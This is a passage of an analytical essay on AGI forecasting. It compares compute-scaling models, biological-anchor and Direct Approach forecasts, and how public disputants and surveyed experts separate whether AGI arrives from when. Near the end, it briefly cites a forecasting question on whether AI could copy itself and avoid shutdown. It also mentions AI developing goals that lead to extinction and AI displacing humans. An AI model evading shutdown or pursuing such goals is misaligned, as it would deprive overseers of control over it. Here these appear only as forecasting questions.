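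Training compute has outpaced the chip supply partly because developers have trained models for longer. Training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Compute growth would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year (5 divided by 1.4), or 0.55 orders of magnitude, unless developers compensate with more chips.

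The leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both developers grew fourfold a year from a combined 20% share, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world supply. Continued fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

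Such spending is already approaching 1% of world output, so even devoting the entire world economy to AI would add only about two orders of magnitude. Financing may run short much earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

If annual spending levelled off, compute could still grow because chips get cheaper. Their performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. In the illustration, compute growth at that rate would push the conditional median from 10 years to 29 but leave the incidence at 80%. *Trends in AI* describes these gains as uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling, so 0.17 is not a dependable long-run rate. *Slowdown After 2028* projects a slowdown of similar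 size, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the scaling of the first six years or so after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years.

Some forecasters don't expect the slowdown so soon. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argued that the exponential trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will probably continue until 2030. Construction times also look less restrictive than they did. An earlier Epoch AI essay forecast Meta's Hyperion data centre for late 2029 or 2030, but *Trends in AI* now projects that it will have more than twice the capacity of today's largest site by January 2028.

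All of these limits restrict how fast compute can grow. A ceiling would also require chips to stop getting cheaper and better algorithms to stop compensating for slower compute growth.

### Do algorithms slow down with compute?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters therefore often work with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If C(t) stands for effective compute, its growth when the supply of chips slows depends partly on whether algorithms keep improving.

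Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithmic progress would slow too, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Their measure of capability is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a system completes with 50% reliability. In their model, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A. Efficiency improves according to

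dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments and β and λ are positive constants. The larger β is, the harder new improvements are to find as algorithms get better. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If compute for training and for experiments both grow half as fast, algorithms therefore also improve half as fast, and so does the time horizon.

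Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, though their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Together with current growth in training compute, this increases effective compute by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. Halving only the growth in physical compute would reduce that to about 0.9, but if algorithmic progress slowed with it, the total would be only 0.6. If the model includes human researchers as well as compute, the effect is slightly smaller, and halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

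They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the current trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more, as in the illustration, where halving the growth rate delays AGI by four years if it requires 2 orders of magnitude and by 16 years if it requires 8.

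The equation also implies that algorithms would keep improving if experimental compute stopped growing. With E constant, A raised to the power β increases by the same amount each year. The yearly gains then shrink roughly like the series 5/10, 5/11, 5/12, whose sum has no limit. In this model, a permanent freeze on compute would delay every milestone but make none impossible.

This depends on the time horizon rising steadily with effective compute, however far compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, straight lines with a common slope fitted fairly well, but the largest models fell somewhat below them. A bending curve fitted better and lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

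The formula they used for the bent curve approaches an upper limit as compute grows, so tasks beyond a certain length would stay out of reach with any amount of compute. They do not discuss this consequence. Two model families are too few to decide between the bent curve, which raises a doubt about feasibility, and the other curve, which implies only delays.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional compute. If one occurred, a limit on chips would matter much less.

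### How older models treat "never"

The best-known compute-based forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It concerns transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. The table gives each comparison's weight and median compute requirement, as summarised by Epoch AI.

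| Basis of the requirement | Weight | Median number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized neural network, short tasks | 15% | 10³² |
| Size of the human genome | 10% | 10³³ |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium tasks | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized neural network, long tasks | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
| All of the above are too low | 10% | – |

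"Short" and "long" refer to how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network has improved it. That amount is equivalent to up to about 17 minutes of human experience in the short case and up to about 30 years in the long case.

Cotra then projected when a developer could afford these amounts, with limits on all three sources of growth. Spending on one training run cannot exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP, hardware prices stop falling after a millionfold improvement, and algorithmic progress has a cap that depends on the comparison. The resulting probability of TAI is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

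That leaves 22% for later or never. If the 10% weight on higher requirements contributes nothing before 2100, about 12 points must come from requirements the model includes but nobody could afford by then. Most of those points are probably due to the caps, because once all three apply, only economic growth can raise the supply further. The published total therefore does not separate the model's explicit doubt about the requirement from the effect of the caps.

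The deadline of 2100 further mixes whether the event occurs with when it occurs. In Cotra's projection, hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so a millionfold improvement takes 50 years. At half that speed it would take 100 years, and some arrivals would move past 2100 even with the same eventual ceiling.

As Hadshar notes, Cotra's report models when the required compute becomes attainable. It considers one path to TAI, which is training a single very large model with methods like those of 2020. Cotra did not regard the report's "never" as a forecast that TAI is impossible. She thought the report underestimated the probability of TAI over long periods, because researchers would probably have found other paths by then. For short periods, she thought its estimate was too high, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays.

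In 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which replaced the biological comparisons with scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's errors to its size and training data. The requirement is roughly the compute needed to write scientific text that a human judge could not reliably distinguish from an expert's. The model runs many simulations, each with its own requirement and growth path. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has exceeded the requirement by then. This is the same calculation as in the illustration, but with uncertain growth.

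With the default settings, TAI arrives by 2030 in 57% of simulations, by 2050 in 85% and by 2100 in 91%. Every simulation has a finite compute requirement, so the model can't represent the possibility that no amount of compute suffices. In the remaining 9% of simulations, the supply is therefore still too small in 2100. The size of this group depends on the limits to the share of world output spent on a training run (80% interval 0.0137% to 1.46%), to the gains from specialised chips and to total algorithmic progress, whose median limit is about 5 orders of magnitude.

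Until January 2024, Epoch AI's graphs of arrival dates left out even these simulations. Epoch AI scaled the curve to reach 100% within the century, which made the dates conditional on arrival before 2100. Scaling the current results the same way would raise the probability of arrival by 2030 from 57% to 63%, and by 2050 from 85% to 93%.

### What slower growth did to the Direct Approach

Hadshar ran the Direct Approach with inputs from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. They forecast that spending on the largest training run would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, compared with the model's defaults at the time of 34% to 91%. They also expected slower algorithmic progress and somewhat lower initial spending. The estimated requirement stayed the same.

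| Output | Default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2065 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% |

All the changes to the inputs concerned the supply of compute, but the probability of TAI this century fell by 14 points. The averaging rule used for the tournament's AGI forecasts attributes about 10 points of the 32-point gap in 2050 to the probability by 2100 and about 22 to timing before then. A reader who saw only the outputs might think the superforecasters' inputs reflected some doubt about feasibility.

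The drop by 2100 probably reflects the deadline rather than a ceiling. If spending started at $35 million and grew by 8.5% a year, near the middle of the superforecasters' range, the largest run would cost about $19 billion in 2100. If world output grew by 1.9% a year, even the lower end of the model's spending limit would be almost $70 billion by then. Spending would still be rising towards its limit, so more of the simulations would reach TAI in the following century.

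The superforecasters' spending inputs now look far too low for the near term, because *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Their forecast runs to 2050, so it could still prove right on average, but only if spending grows very little or falls after the current boom.

Correcting the growth rate would not bring the model much closer to the superforecasters' beliefs. With their inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the follow-up survey asked for this probability directly. For the tournament's experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The survey defined TAI as AI in a world where real output exceeds its previous record by more than 15% in a single year, so respondents could expect very capable AI and still doubt that growth would be so fast. The rest of the gap could reflect a higher compute requirement,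 doubt about feasibility, or delays between having enough compute and using it, but we can't tell which from these numbers.

### Forecasting the fastest feasible progress

Most simulations of the newer AI Futures Model reach AGI mainly through better software, but the model still depends on compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues use it to forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff, and then more general abilities. The 2025 version extrapolated METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute, allowing for AI speeding up its own development and for slower growth in compute and staff. The slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of a five-year delay relative to the team's previous model.

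The model largely assumes that AGI is feasible. The modelers expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, so they prefer a curve on which the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. Kokotajlo writes that a model this detailed is appropriate only after considering whether AGI is possible at all. He and Lifland then adjusted the output by judgment. Kokotajlo left a 6% probability that there will still be no AGI in 2050, and Lifland moved his 90th percentile date for an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. Both adjustments allow for AI arriving very late as well as never.

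In August 2026, the team added a forecast based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. A simplified version uses Kokotajlo's median estimates of an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took ten months, the wait would be 42 months. Exponential growth eventually reaches any finite threshold, so this version has an incidence of 100% unless growth stops.

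The same update clarified that the forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Some forecasters had already assumed this, although the earlier documentation implied the opposite. The assumption excludes political limits on compute, much as the 2023 survey question about all tasks excluded a major disruption of science.

Estimating the probability that an Automated Coder will actually arrive requires adding that possibility back. The forecaster Brendan Halstead lowered the model's figure of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80% to allow for the model's limitations. If there is a one-in-four chance that a permanent cap takes effect in time to prevent an Automated Coder, and that chance is the same whatever the technical date, the probability falls to 0.75 × 80%, or 60%. In practice, governments would need time to agree on a cap, so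 it would mostly prevent late arrivals. The conditional date would then be earlier than in the published forecast, as in the ceiling case.

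## What named disputants about AGI disagree on

People who argue about AGI in public seldom give both a probability that it will arrive and a date. They usually offer a sentence or two, and readers have to work out which of these it concerns. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He is rejecting one way of building AGI, though his statement is easily mistaken for a prediction that AGI will never arrive.

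### Routes and the event

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that reaching general intelligence this way is technologically impossible while basic research problems remain unsolved. One such problem is that AI models cannot learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text. According to the essay, more computing power or data would not help, because the problem is not a shortage of either. But the essay also grants that "everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe", so it disagrees with other forecasters about when general intelligence will arrive.

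Doubt about one method should lower the probability of AGI less when other methods are more likely to succeed. Let p be the chance that language models lead to AGI, and r the chance that some other approach succeeds if they don't. The incidence is then p + (1 − p)·r. If someone becomes convinced that language models cannot lead to AGI, her estimate of the incidence falls to r, a drop of p·(1 − r).

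Suppose p is 50%, and AGI would take 10 years with language models and 30 with another approach. If r is 80%, ruling out language models mostly changes the timing. The incidence falls only from 90% to 80%, but the chance of AGI within ten years drops from 50% to zero, and the conditional median moves from 10 years to 30. If r is 20%, ruling out language models lowers the incidence from 60% to 20%, which casts serious doubt on whether AGI will ever arrive.

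The value of r depends on why someone rejects language models. A critic who thinks these models learn too little from video can expect a different design to do better, while one who thinks no machine could ever understand anything should put r near zero. LeCun does not state his r in the sentence, but he would be unlikely to single out language models if he thought every machine would fail.

*Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) summarizes eight interviews from January 2026 with LeCun, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others. The missing abilities they discuss include continual learning (acquiring knowledge after training ends), long-horizon planning, world models (internal models of how an environment behaves) and robustness. A missing ability delays AGI until somebody develops it, and prevents AGI only if nobody ever does. A long list of missing abilities can affect both when AGI arrives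 and whether it ever does. If AGI needs four advances, each with a 50% chance of coming within ten years and a 90% chance of ever coming, the chance of having all four is 6% within ten years and 66% ever. This assumes that the advances are independent, which is probably too pessimistic, since one discovery might produce several of them.

### Claims about speed and reliability

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his series about AI and compute. This is a claim about when AGI will arrive, unless the slowdown ends in a ceiling below what AGI requires. Predictions that shortages of electricity or memory chips will hold AI back are also about timing, because new power stations and factories could end a shortage.

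Kokotajlo and Lifland expect fast progress. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project, through which they publish their forecasts, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had "moved from late 2029 to mid 2028" and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The reasons include a new version of METR's time horizon measurements and data from newly evaluated models, which bear on how fast AI is improving. But a median in 2028 also implies at least a 50% chance that the event happens at all, so a reader who disagrees with the date could be disputing whether it will happen or when. She could also accept the date and still doubt AGI, because an Automated Coder only has to replace programmers.

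Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". The news agency ANI reported that he also called for companies and countries to coordinate on the pace of progress. He is not forecasting that AGI will never arrive. A slowdown that delayed AGI by a year or two would leave the incidence almost unchanged.

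Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the reliability of language models, is harder to classify. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to the newspaper Expansión, but that is a judgment about an existing system. His criticism implies a later date for AGI if developers can make such systems reliable with more work. If unreliability is built into language models, he is rejecting them as a route to AGI, as LeCun does.

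| Disputant | Position | What it implies about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Language models are not a viable path | Whether, for one route; undetermined for AGI |
| Marcus | Current systems are unreliable and not AGI | Undetermined |
| Ord | Progress slows from 2027 | When |
| People who expect power or chip shortages | Supply will hold AI back | When, unless the shortage is permanent |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | An Automated Coder will come sooner than they had forecast | When, with a high probability taken for granted |
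| Amodei | Developers should slow the pace | When |

None of these disputants claims that AGI will never arrive. They are a few prominent people, so this doesn't show that such a view is rare, but it does suggest that the most visible arguments are mostly about timing.

### Delay or prevention

A pause in AI development delays AGI, while a catastrophe that ended research for good would be a competing event. A delay can also lower the incidence, because it leaves more time for a competing event to come first. If AGI would take ten years and there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would prevent it, the chance that AGI arrives is about 90%. A two-year slowdown lowers it to 89%, and a twenty-year pause to 74%. This calculation treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed, but people who favour a pause usually hope it would make the world safer.

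A permanent ban would also prevent AGI, but a law can be reversed and a death can't. A ban that is repealed after 30 years was only a long pause, and nobody can be sure in the first year whether a ban will last. A forecaster who expects a ban therefore has to estimate how likely it is to last and to work in every country that could build AGI.

The definition of AGI can decide which case applies. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel forecast when AGI would be "commercially available". If developers built such a system but a government permanently banned its sale, AGI would never arrive under this definition. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round of the survey, which included a question about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Restricting one model would barely affect the incidence if a competitor could release another.

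The same round included a question about a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. A disaster on that scale might set AI research back by decades without ending it. An AI-caused catastrophe is a competing event only if it comes before AGI, which rules out any catastrophe that AGI itself causes.

### What a stricter definition changes

If every system that meets a strict definition of AGI also meets a loose one, the strict event can never be more likely than the loose one to have happened by a given date. Its unconditional median is therefore the same or later, or doesn't exist. Its conditional median can still be earlier, as it was with the ceiling on compute. Suppose there is a 40% chance of fast progress, in which AI meets the loose definition in 2035 and the strict one in 2040. Otherwise, it meets the loose definition in 2070 and never meets the strict one. The loose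 event is certain to happen and has a median of 2070. The strict event has an incidence of only 40%, but its conditional median is 2040, 30 years earlier.

Many definitions of AGI aren't ordered in this way. 80,000 Hours criticizes the definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict and too loose. It requires general robotic abilities, which a system wouldn't need for most remote jobs. It also leaves out long-term independent work and original scientific insight, so a system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, two years later than their estimate from a year earlier. A critic with a different definition could give another date without expecting AI to develop any differently.

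*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under researchers' direction, concludes that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training in the same organizations often reach very different conclusions from the same data. The report also notes that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier, while the median for full automation of labour became 48 years earlier, moving from 2164 to 2116. The larger shift doesn't necessarily mean that researchers changed their minds more about automation, because when a forecast's cumulative probability rises slowly over time, a change of a few percentage points can move the median by decades.

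### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Institute's published highlights leave out the answers, but even the full answers might not separate doubts about whether AGI will arrive from doubts about when, because the question set a deadline. The median expert's answers imply an 80% chance of no AGI by 2039, and 60 of those 80 percentage points are for arrival later in the century. Most of the reasons for doubting AGI by 2040 could therefore be reasons to expect it later.

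An earlier study included a much longer horizon. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields, and nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts over eight weeks in spring 2023.

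| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, start of study | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, end of study | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the primary force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two groups gave it practically the same probability, so the sceptics did not doubt that something close to AGI would arrive this century. But some expected a long tail of tasks to still require people, or thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm.

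They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, 405 years later than the other group's. The question asked "By what year, if ever", so participants could answer "never". A group's median would still be a year if fewer than half its members did so, which means a few sceptics may have thought it would never happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives only a preliminary answer to why the sceptics expect such a long gap between powerful AI and displacement, and calls for more research.

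The question in the last row of the table covers a longer period, 1,000 years, and also counts a 50% fall in population and very low human well-being as severe harm. The two groups' estimates differ by only 10 points on this question. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly. The disagreement about catastrophe may therefore have been largely about timing, but the broader definition of harm could also have brought the estimates closer together.

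A rough calculation suggests that the shorter period and the narrower definition of catastrophe both matter. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. That is one-thirteenth of 30%, but still 19 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. The rest of the drop must come from the narrower definition, from an expectation that harm will come late, or from combining medians that belong to different people. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed forecasts of the same outcome over both periods.

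Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement. One is when AI will far exceed people in every relevant domain. The others are how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Because these three concern what follows from very capable AI, a low estimate of catastrophe is poor evidence that someone doubts AGI. The earlier tournament had a similar but smaller split. AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

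The groups also differed in their deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader commenting on the Institute's summary of the study suggested that this reliance on theory may just come with the position, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue that the past is a poor guide. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of who has to make them.

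### Do people with later dates expect slower benchmarks?

If forecasters disagree about AGI because they expect different rates of progress, they should also disagree about next year's test scores. Epoch AI examined this in its review of a survey of 421 people's forecasts for AI in 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers, and the group was unusually confident that advanced AI was near. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

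Those who expected AGI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that the two forecasts need not go together, since someone can expect rapid gains and still give a late date because she thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. In the compute model, one person could give a later date because she expects developers' compute to grow more slowly, and another because she thinks AGI requires more compute. Only the first would predict lower benchmark scores next year.

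| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

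The forecasters who expected the machines after 2030 did slightly better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, so one year of results did little to settle which dates are right. The survey's finding is about timing, because 90% of respondents expected the machines by 2040 and few seriously doubted that they would ever arrive.

### Observations that would separate the camps

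Progress on long software tasks should help settle disagreements about how fast AI will improve. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached about three hours by May 2026. If a model reaches eight hours in 2028, the public's median forecast will have been nine years too late. Erdil could still argue for a late date, because he doubts what benchmarks measure.

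A stalled benchmark would not be clear evidence for the slow side either. Scores can level off because of flaws in the test, much as a survival curve can level off because doctors have stopped scanning. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

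Practical results are more relevant to the dispute between Lifland and Erdil. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, which surprised even this optimistic group. That counts somewhat against the view that benchmark gains have little practical value, but a company can earn a lot from systems that still need constant supervision. The RAND report suggests more direct signs, such as AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to move late dates earlier.

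The growth of compute over the next few years will show whether Ord is right to expect a slowdown, regardless of what happens with AGI. A system built around a language model would refute LeCun's claim if it met an agreed definition of AGI. If language models stalled, his claim would look stronger, but it would be just as uncertain as before whether another approach would succeed.

It will be much harder to distinguish people who expect AGI late from people who expect it never than from people who expect it early. Suppose an early forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 90% chance of it ever arriving, a late forecaster gives 5% and 90%, and a doubter gives 5% and 10%. If AGI arrives by 2035, the evidence favours the early forecaster over each of the others by ten to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours each of the others over the early forecaster by less than two to one (95%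 against 50%). Neither outcome distinguishes the late forecaster from the doubter, because they gave the same probability for 2035.

Evidence by 2030 will probably not settle the dispute about catastrophe either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which developments by then would change their minds. One of the most informative was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities looked even less informative.
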